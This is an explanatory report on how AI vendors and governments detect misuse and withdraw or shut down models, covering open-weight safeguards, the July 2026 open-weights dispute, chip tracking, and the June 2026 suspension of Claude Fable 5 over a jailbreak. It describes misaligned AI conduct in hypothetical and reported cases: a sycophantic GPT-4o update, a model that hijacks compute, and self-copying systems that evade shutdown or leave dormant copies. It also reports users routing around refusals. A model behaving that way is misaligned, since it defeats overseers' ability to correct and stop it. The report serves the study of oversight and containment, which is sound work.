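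In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian influence operation in Latin America and gave the operation the second-highest of six grades for reach. OpenAI had never before disrupted an operation at that level. But the operators had mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators lost a useful tool for office work, but it is much less clear whether the ban hurt their campaign.

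People whose accounts are banned often come back. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian network that OpenAI had to ban again a year after exposing it. A ban makes misuse harder because the operator needs new identities, payment cards and network addresses, but this doesn't deter a determined operator.

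### What threat reports leave out

A vendor can report only the misuse it finds. Nobody knows whether the cases above are most of the serious ones or a small fraction, and a fall in reported cases could mean that there is less misuse or that people are hiding it better. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may explain part of the rise in their risk scores. The 832 accounts they studied are also a subset, chosen because the evidence on them was detailed enough to classify. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse.

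Harm is difficult to measure even in known cases. OpenAI estimated that one Cambodian romance scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it could not check their claims. Scammers who report to a boss have reasons to exaggerate. For influence operations, Anthropic cannot directly see what happens to material after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public sources and other platforms.

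Vendors also have an interest in publishing threat reports, which advertise their vigilance and support the case for keeping models hosted. That is no reason to disbelieve the individual cases, some of which outside investigators helped to establish. But a buyer or lawmaker who wants to know how well monitoring works should ask for a miss rate, the share of misuse that monitoring fails to catch. A vendor could estimate it by having testers run realistic misuse through ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring team, and counting how much the team misses.

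### How long safeguards last in open weights

Casper and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models can only hope to make safeguards take more resources to remove, since enough further training can undo them. Thousands of open text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled are already in circulation.

The most promising method is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens still contains the answers, whereas a filtered model would have to be taught them, which takes data, skill and computing time. In a 2025 experiment, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to teach the models that material. The filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 further training steps on 300 million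 tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as many as models protected by earlier methods. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt.

However, Casper and colleagues cite a test in which a form of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does little against general tendencies, such as toxicity, or for narrow scientific topics. It may not suit hacking at all, because a model without knowledge of how to attack software is not much use for defending it.

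In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. Later that year a team led by Xiangyu Qi found that modest changes to the test conditions made such safeguards fail. A developer should therefore not rely on such a result until people who want to break the safeguard have tried to.

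The remaining option is to test the model after modification. In its 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI argued that a developer should test an open model in the altered forms that a malicious user could feasibly produce. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. It was still less capable than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, though slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. Such a test shows a realistic worst case while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights, but it does not make them safer.

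Removing a model after publication achieves much less. In August 2024, the AI company Runway deleted the best-known copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, almost two years after the model's release. By then, Stanford researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in the collection that supplied its training data. Another account uploaded a copy to the same site, so the deletion mostly affected people whose software fetched the file from Runway's page, and they only had to change the address. Copies on people's own machines remained. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse.

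### The marginal-risk argument

Defenders of open weights reply that none of this settles whether a release does harm, because a criminal who cannot get one model may use another. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of the closed models, open models and other tools people already have. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted this test in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to restrict open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later, and advised the government to monitor the risks.

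dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, applies the idea twice. A government should block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, and that blocking it would substantially reduce the danger. A rule that just sends people to a foreign download site fails the second condition. The author had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open model met the first, but expected one to do so eventually.

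If developers apply the test one release at a time, each new open model may pass because it adds only a little to what the previous one made possible. After ten releases, the total increase may be one that nobody would have approved at the start. A fixed threshold for dangerous capabilities avoids this problem, but it sometimes blocks a model that adds nothing to what was already possible.

There are clear examples of people switching models to get around restrictions. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The chikungunya platform's developer built a mechanism that sent biology questions to more permissive models, and tested it by checking that the questions did not reach Claude.

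Other users stay with the vendor's models. The bird-flu researcher kept working with Anthropic's weakest models, and switched to another when Anthropic retired the first. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who used ChatGPT, through software that hid their location, to criticise American AI. They could have run Chinese open-weight models instead, and OpenAI could not tell why they didn't. However, these examples come from vendors' logs, and people who switch to a downloaded model usually disappear from those, so switching will tend to look rarer than it is.

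### The dispute of July 2026

Marginal risk became a political issue when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American ones. Around 20 July, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration were considering ways to restrict advanced Chinese open-weight models in the United States, according to The State of AI. On 24 July, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter defending open weights (Fortune, 2026). Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the weekend. Anthropic did not, an absence that Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) called notable. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, later counted 235 signatories.

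Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single provider. It acknowledges that a developer loses control of weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that a ban is the wrong remedy. Its reasons are that defenders need models of similar strength if attackers have advanced AI, and that many outside researchers will find faults that one company would miss. It adds that closed models can fail too, and that if a few of them dominate, each failure affects more people.

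Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) quotes his reply of 27 July that he had "never advocated" one. In the full statement, which Anthropic published, he agrees with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He also considers a ban on business use pointless as a safety measure, because legitimate American companies are unlikely to be the ones misusing a model. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter controls on chip exports to China.

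He disputes the letter's claim about defence, arguing that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting a population would take years even in the best case. This is the main disagreement between the two sides, and the answer probably differs by field. In software, a company can sometimes fix a flaw in days and send the repair to everyone, so wide access to a good model may well favour defenders.

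Both sides have commercial motives. The State of AI points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models. Anthropic sells closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic's argument about China is about which country has a capability, which makes it a matter of US policy, not safety. The firm also finds Anthropic's complaint about distillation hard to accept from an industry that has faced lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books.

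Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The letter defends it as a common and legitimate technique but accepts that unlawful extraction from closed models calls for targeted legal remedies. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and of saving at least some of the answers as training material. If the accusation is right, vendors have a second reason to monitor accounts, which is to catch distillation. Distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards, so a vendor that fails to stop it helps create an unguarded model that its banned customers can use instead.

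### Working out what a block achieves

Suppose 1,000 people each try once to misuse a hosted model, and the vendor blocks 600 of them and misses 400. Half of those blocked give up, and the other half succeed with an equally capable open model. The vendor records 600 blocked attempts, but its control has prevented misuse by only 300 people.

Blocking attempts prevents more misuse if the open model is less capable. Suppose the attempts depend on an ability that a closed model has just acquired, and that they are spread evenly over the following year. Until open models catch up, people who switch to them fail, so every block prevents misuse. After that, only half of the blocks do.

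| Lead of closed over open models | Stopped before open models catch up | Stopped afterwards | Total stopped in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 months | 150 | 225 | 375 |
| 6 months | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| 12 months | 600 | 0 | 600 |

The control stops 25 more attempts for each month of lead. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues cited estimates of 6 to 12 months, at which the control would stop 450 to 600 attempts, but those estimates rest on older data. Since then Kimi K3 has come close to the American frontier, and Amodei writes that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of it. If the lead is three months, the control stops 375 attempts, only 75 more than with no lead.

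The assumption that half of the people switch matters more than the lead. If 80 per cent switched, the control would stop 120 attempts with no lead and 240 with a three-month lead. The people who switch are also likely to be more skilled and determined, so the attempts that a vendor stops may be the less dangerous ones. The control only delays someone who can wait three months for the next open model.

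Closed models' lead over open ones makes no difference for abilities that open models already have. An open model can write a convincing romance-scam message today, so blocking such messages on a hosted service stops only people who would not bother to switch. Less burdensome controls, such as filters and account bans, are still worthwhile, but storing every business customer's text for a month is harder to justify. More burdensome controls, such as keeping records, verifying customers and withholding the weights, make most sense for new abilities that could cause very great harm.

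Even then, vendor control mostly gains time. OpenAI expected in 2024 that the abilities of the best models would eventually spread widely, and proposed using the time before then to give operators of critical infrastructure early access for defence and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Three months may be enough to repair important software, but it is far too short for the biological defences Amodei has in mind, which would have to begin before the model exists.

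## Preparing to withdraw or shut down a model

Bans and filters deal with people who misuse a model that otherwise works as intended. If the model itself is faulty, or if too many people have bypassed its safeguards to ban them one at a time, the vendor has to take some or all of the model out of service, perhaps within hours, while customers depend on it.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts a plan from computer security for withdrawing or shutting down a model: prepare, monitor, act, then recover. Its five kinds of correction are limits on particular users, request rates, features and uses, plus full shutdown. During an incident, these amount to blocking one user, disabling one capability, rolling back to an older version, or stopping every copy. The vendor should normally choose the option that stops the harm while disrupting the fewest innocent customers.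 The plan does not cover open-weight models.

### Blocking one user

The vendor cancels the account's keys and ends any running sessions, since a long task might otherwise continue after its key is cancelled. It saves the logs, looks for linked accounts, and tells the user how to appeal. If a key was stolen, the vendor cancels it and gives the owner a new one.

O'Brien and colleagues separate containing an incident from fixing its cause. Suppose someone has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Closing that person's account contains the incident only if the design has not already circulated. In either case, the model could still help someone else design one, so the vendor also has to deal with that capability.

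### Disabling one capability

In February 2024 Google temporarily stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after discovering a problem with the pictures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a minor example of an emergency response. A vendor can also filter out one kind of answer, cut a model off from tools such as web browsing, or stop customers from training it further.

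The vendor first reproduces the fault and chooses the narrowest block that covers it. It tries the block on a small share of traffic, checking that the fault has gone and that unrelated requests still work. It then extends the block to everyone and tells customers what they have lost. In an emergency, it may have to use a cruder measure first. Anthropic's published record of changes to its safety policy (2026) includes a plan from October 2024 for new jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. If the company could not patch one immediately, it would strengthen the safety instructions in the model's prompt while it worked on the patch.

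Limiting the rate of requests can be enough to stop misuse without withdrawing the model. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send each hour. The higher limit makes it practical for the first time to run the model as an agent that works unattended for long periods, and some people use such agents for political destabilisation and to steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except emergency services, energy companies and similar customers that it has approved in advance. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and adding safeguards before raising the limit again.

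Retraining is less certain to work, because a model trained to refuse still contains the answers. The vendor should keep the filter in place after retraining.

### Rolling back to an older version

OpenAI's reversal of its over-flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a small, well-documented rollback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update to ChatGPT users over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It monitored use of the new version for the next two days, and by Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users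 got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days, even though conditions were close to ideal for a rollback. OpenAI ran the service itself, still had the old version, and needed nobody's permission to restore it. A vendor with copies on customers' machines should expect a rollback to take longer.

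Much of the delay came before OpenAI decided to act. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched anyway. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the measurements look good.

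To roll back to an earlier model, a vendor needs that model's weights, filters and system prompt, and enough processors to run both versions during the change. The vendor moves a little traffic first, checks the answers, and then moves the rest. Customers whose software relies on a feature of the newer version need a warning, because the older one may reject their requests.

The older version may have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that hijacks requests to other copies of itself to get more computing power. The company shuts it down and does not bring back earlier models until it has tested them for the same tendency.

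### Stopping every copy

Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days in 2022. Few customers had built anything on either. Stopping a model that businesses already use, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, affects many more people.

A full stop combines a withdrawal with a recall of existing copies. The order of the steps matters:

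1. Close new sign-ups, take down download links, and tell cloud partners not to start any more copies.
2. Move customers whose work affects people's safety to their fallbacks.
3. Stop the hosted copies, including those at cloud partners, and send test requests to confirm that they fail.
4. Refuse new keys to connected servers on customers' premises. Telephone the customers whose servers are offline, and ask each for written confirmation that the model has stopped.
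5. Publish a warning for anyone whose copy the vendor doesn't know about.
6. Store the weights and logs offline for investigators, and require a separate decision before anyone restarts the model.

Some dangers are urgent enough to justify taking the third step before the second. The vendor may also be tempted to leave the model running for a few trusted customers. In another invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company decides against this because attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue using the model. O'Brien and colleagues also list destroying the model and its data as a form of shutdown, but this is rarely a sensible first move because it destroys evidence and rules out a repair.

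### What has to exist beforehand

In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* described the response to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens after a report.

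Companies' safety frameworks concentrate on whether to release a model. The evaluation organisation METR collected their wording in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, and Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses Amazon's threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's framework at the time went further, saying the company would "de-deploy" a model and substitute a less capable one if it could not protect the model adequately, even with temporary measures.

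Anthropic rewrote that policy completely in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that the rewrite dropped a commitment to pause development when safety measures were inadequate, and that Anthropic cited the difficulty of acting alone. An April revision stated that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Because a vendor can revise its own policy, a buyer should put any promise about shutdown in the contract. Law and official codes can also add duties. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks are unacceptable.

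The vendor first needs an inventory of the model's copies. O'Brien and colleagues advise recording who uses the model and how they access it, who else holds the complete model, and where it runs. For each copy, the vendor should also record the version, whether it can stop that copy remotely, and whom to call at night. The inventory should include an estimate of the copies the vendor cannot account for, because omitting them would make the recall look more complete than it was.

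Someone on duty must have the authority to act, because an emergency can move faster than many companies can arrange a meeting. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Toyota let any production-line worker stop the line by pulling a cord. In the case of the model that hijacked requests, the chief executive is asleep, so the head of the night security team consults the written plan and orders the shutdown alone. By contrast, OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, leaves final deployment decisions to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That is reasonable for a launch, but in an emergency it works only if the designated person is available.

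The plan should include a trigger for each act. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. A vendor could attach one of the four acts to each level, with automatic blocks for the dangers that develop fastest. The vendor should adjust the thresholds regularly, because staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore them, and every unnecessary shutdown makes customers less willing to accept the next one.

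The vendor also has to test the command that stops the model by stopping real copies, starting with a few that nobody depends on, and timing how long it takes. A tabletop exercise can reveal that two managers each thought the other was in charge, but not that one cloud partner's servers don't respond to the command.

Customers need fallbacks, and O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require one wherever an interruption could cause serious harm. The hospital's paper triage chart is a fallback only if the nurses have practised with it recently. Where no fallback would be good enough, the customer should limit how much it relies on the model from the start.

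Contracts should also specify in advance how a shutdown affects service guarantees and payments. A vendor that has guaranteed a minimum level of service may hesitate to stop a dangerous model, or may restart it too early, so the guarantee should exclude emergency shutdowns, and the customer should receive a refund or credit. Vendors may also fear losing customers to a less careful rival during a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies could pool some of the losses from shutdowns, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs.

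### Protecting the switch

Anyone who steals control of a shutdown command can cut off every customer at once, and an employee can do the same by mistake. The command becomes more valuable to an attacker as it reaches more copies of the model.

A model's off switch would need a trusted channel from the vendor to its customers, and attackers who broke into the vendor could use that channel too. This happened with software updates in the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020. Intruders got into the company's process for producing updates and used it to send malicious code to thousands of customers, who had little reason to distrust the code because it arrived as a genuine update.

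Mistakes can do as much damage as theft. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines needed manual repair. Sending the update to a small group first would probably have exposed the fault.

Vendors can defend against theft by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, each with a separate physical security key. In 2024, Anthropic planned a similar rule to prevent theft of its model weights, under which an employee would need a hardware device, a stated reason and a colleague's approval to access them. Each shutdown command should also name the model and customers it applies to and expire after a short time, so that a thief cannot reuse an old command. The vendor should keep a record that the people giving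 the orders cannot edit.

Requiring two approvals slows the response, so the vendor should reserve it for the most disruptive actions. One analyst can block a user, and the duty manager can disable a capability or start a rollback. Restarting a stopped model can wait, so it should require more approval than stopping it did.

### A thousand installations

Suppose a vendor's model is running in 1,000 places. The vendor or its cloud partners host 900 copies, customers run 80 on their own offline servers, and 20 are unknown, perhaps because someone stole or leaked the weights. If the vendor orders every copy to be shut down, all the hosted copies stop, customers shut down 90 per cent of the offline copies, and the unknown copies keep running.

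| Type of installation | Before | Stopped | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Customer-hosted | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Unknown | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 972 | 28 |

The recall has stopped 97.2 per cent of the installations. This figure depends heavily on the hosted copies. If the command had failed at a single cloud partner with 100 copies, 128 installations would still be running.

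For an ordinary fault, 28 installations may be few enough. If each installation handles 100 patients a day and misjudges one in every thousand, the errors fall from 100 a day to about 3. The vendor can keep calling the eight customers who ignored the notice, and most of them have good reason to cooperate because the fault hurts their own patients.

A determined attacker needs only one working copy, which is probably among the 28, because someone who stole the weights will not obey a recall notice. The recall may have stopped nearly all honest use without stopping any dangerous use. It still helps if the attacker used a hosted account and has no copy of the weights.

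A system that copies itself is harder to shut down. If each surviving copy makes one more every day, 28 copies become 896 after five days and pass 1,000 on the sixth. Persuading all eight disobedient customers to stop would leave 20 copies, which would also pass 1,000 on the sixth day. Finding and stopping half of the 28 would delay the growth by one day. Real copies would not spread this smoothly, because each needs powerful processors. Even so, a vendor facing such a system has to cut off the places where it could run, as well as the copies it knows about.

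Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes accidents from cases where a system works against its operators. When AI systems cause harm by interacting too fast for people to oversee, automatic circuit breakers can interrupt them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. An adversarial system may adapt to each measure, so the response has to escalate, from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks and computing centres and, in the worst case, electricity supplies. Such a system might also leave dormant copies on other devices that restart once the restrictions end, so Gruetzemacher wants responders to remove the threat completely before they lift any restriction.

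This plan is for events that have not happened, and its most extreme measures could kill people who depend on electricity for life support. Circuit breakers are much easier to justify now because they cost little and also work against ordinary faults. Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if a system gains control of enough resources before anyone notices, which is a reason to spend at least as much on detection as on the switch.

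### Control through chips

Large models need specialised processors, most of them designed by Nvidia, so governments have considered controlling the hardware as well as the software. Most large deployments run in data centres owned by cloud companies, so the simplest method is for those companies to stop serving a customer or disconnect the machines. This requires no change to the chips, but it does not affect those in private or hidden data centres.

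A location check would show where such a chip is. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip answers with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals travel at most about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending the question, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away and so cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, since a busy network also causes delay. The check also fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key and uses it elsewhere.

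An expiring licence would let the chip work for a fixed time or a fixed amount of computing. A protected part of the chip would verify the licence and keep count, and the chip would slow down or stop when the licence ran out. This would work even on a chip kept offline, as a smuggler would probably prefer. However, an honest owner would lose full use of the chip if the issuer went out of business or refused to renew, and a 30-day licence would expire far too late to stop the self-copying system in the example.

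Remote disabling would be faster, as the chip would stop when it received a signed command. But an owner could block the command by disconnecting the machine, unless the chip also stopped whenever it lost contact. Both methods would act on the hardware, not the model, so disabling a chip would interrupt everything running on it, and someone who had copied the weights could move them to a chip without the control.

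The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, mainly concerns the location of advanced AI chips. As drafted, it would require a way to track them and prevent smuggling to China, using inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

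The act was not yet law in early December 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills. The most important would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A few days later, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the package (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). Location checks will become law only if the final text includes them.

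China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with US export rules, contained a "backdoor", a hidden means of access. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and American experts' claims that the technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, Chinese authorities reportedly urged local companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

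David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, made Nvidia's case in a blog post that August, arguing that a kill switch built into a chip is a permanent weakness because hackers and hostile governments would look for it and the owner could not remove it. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s to encrypt communications while giving officials a built-in means of access. Researchers found flaws in it, and it failed. Reber accepted that remotely locating or wiping a lost phone is useful, but said those are optional software features that the owner controls. He also warned that built-in switches would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, though the Chinese reaction to the H20 suggests that suspicion alone can reduce sales.

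Supporters of the act reply that checking a chip's location does not give anyone the power to turn it off. They also argue that tracking could help exports. According to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, three companies told congressional leaders that better verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals. The companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit. Smuggling is still a real problem. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting servers and AI technology worth 2.5 billion dollars to China.

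The supporters are right that a location check and a kill switch are different things, and Reber's strongest objections apply to the switch. But the two overlap somewhat in practice. In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he also wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence, which would let whoever issues the licences disable the chips. A buyer outside the United States could accept the location check and still reasonably worry about what a later law might add. That buyer would want to know whether the chip's protected software can accept new functions after the sale, and who can approve them.

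## The June 2026 suspension of two Claude models

In June 2026, the US government took two Anthropic models offline by sending the company a letter. It did not need a switch in anyone's chips, because Anthropic and its cloud partners were running the models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of approved partners. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. In it, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, forbade the company to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night.

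On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. It had been on sale for three days before the suspension, which kept it offline for more than two weeks.

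### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

In the directive, Lutnick required a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered a Canadian engineer in California and Anthropic's foreign staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

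Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for cutting off all users: the order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses, but that would not have identified foreigners inside the United States. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that people can open an account with little more than an email address and disguise their location with cheap software. People who use the models through a business customer are even harder to check, because the vendor sees the customer's key, not which employee or client typed the request.

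This explanation is convincing for the first night, but Anthropic may have been able to restore access sooner for a few customers who could vouch for their staff. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Still, few large employers could have promised that no foreign national would use the model. The letter of 26 June avoided this problem by exempting the foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations, so nobody had to separate them from other staff.

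### What customers lost

Customers got no notice, but Anthropic had some warning, which the two sides describe differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said officials first asked the company to fix the flaw or pull the model and that it refused. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* also reported that the company had dismissed the White House's concerns. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic acknowledged receiving verbal evidence from the government but did not mention a request to withdraw the model.

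The usual figure for the number of people affected, "hundreds of millions", comes from Anthropic, which used it for the number of people it had deployed the model to. That probably means everyone who could have used Fable 5, which is many more than the number who did in three days. Anthropic did not say how many accounts or businesses were using the model when the suspension began.

Legion LegalTech's loss is the best documented. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because ground lost to competitors during a suspension cannot be regained. Legion's lawyers were preparing to ask for an urgent court order, which gave them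 good reason to describe the harm in strong terms. The company had used Fable 5 for three days at most, and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were still available.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while it was evaluating the two systems, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Mythos 5 was meant for people like them, who use it to find software flaws before attackers do.

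A customer could depend on Fable 5 without choosing it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that some companies' software adopts the newest model automatically. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to find every tool that could call either model, including through another supplier, and to record when access ended and what replaced it. It also warned them against rerouting work to an older model without checking what they had promised their own clients or whether anyone had validated that model.

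There is little sign that Anthropic compensated customers for the suspension. It apologised on 12 June and thanked its users on 30 June, but offered no payment in either statement. Tech Jacks Solutions, a weak source, described a refund option with a deadline of 20 June and noted that it conflicted with Anthropic's usual no-refund terms. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* reports that subscribers got fewer days of included use after Fable 5 returned than Anthropic had first offered. Anthropic gave some subscribers free credits in July, but its *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) describes them as help with the end of a promotion, not as compensation for the suspension.

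### The flaw and the repair

Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so the government's concern is known mainly from what officials and their allies said elsewhere. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put keeping a consumer product on sale ahead of safety. According to a separate report based on a single source, officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it.

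Anthropic's account of the same jailbreak is much milder. Anthropic says the researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, into writing code that showed how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

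If those tests are right, what Amazon demonstrated added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. The tests do not settle whether someone more skilled could have extended the technique to tasks that only a model as strong as Mythos can perform, which a worried official would want to know. Anthropic, which ran the tests itself and had a suspended product at stake, says the technique exposed no such abilities and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

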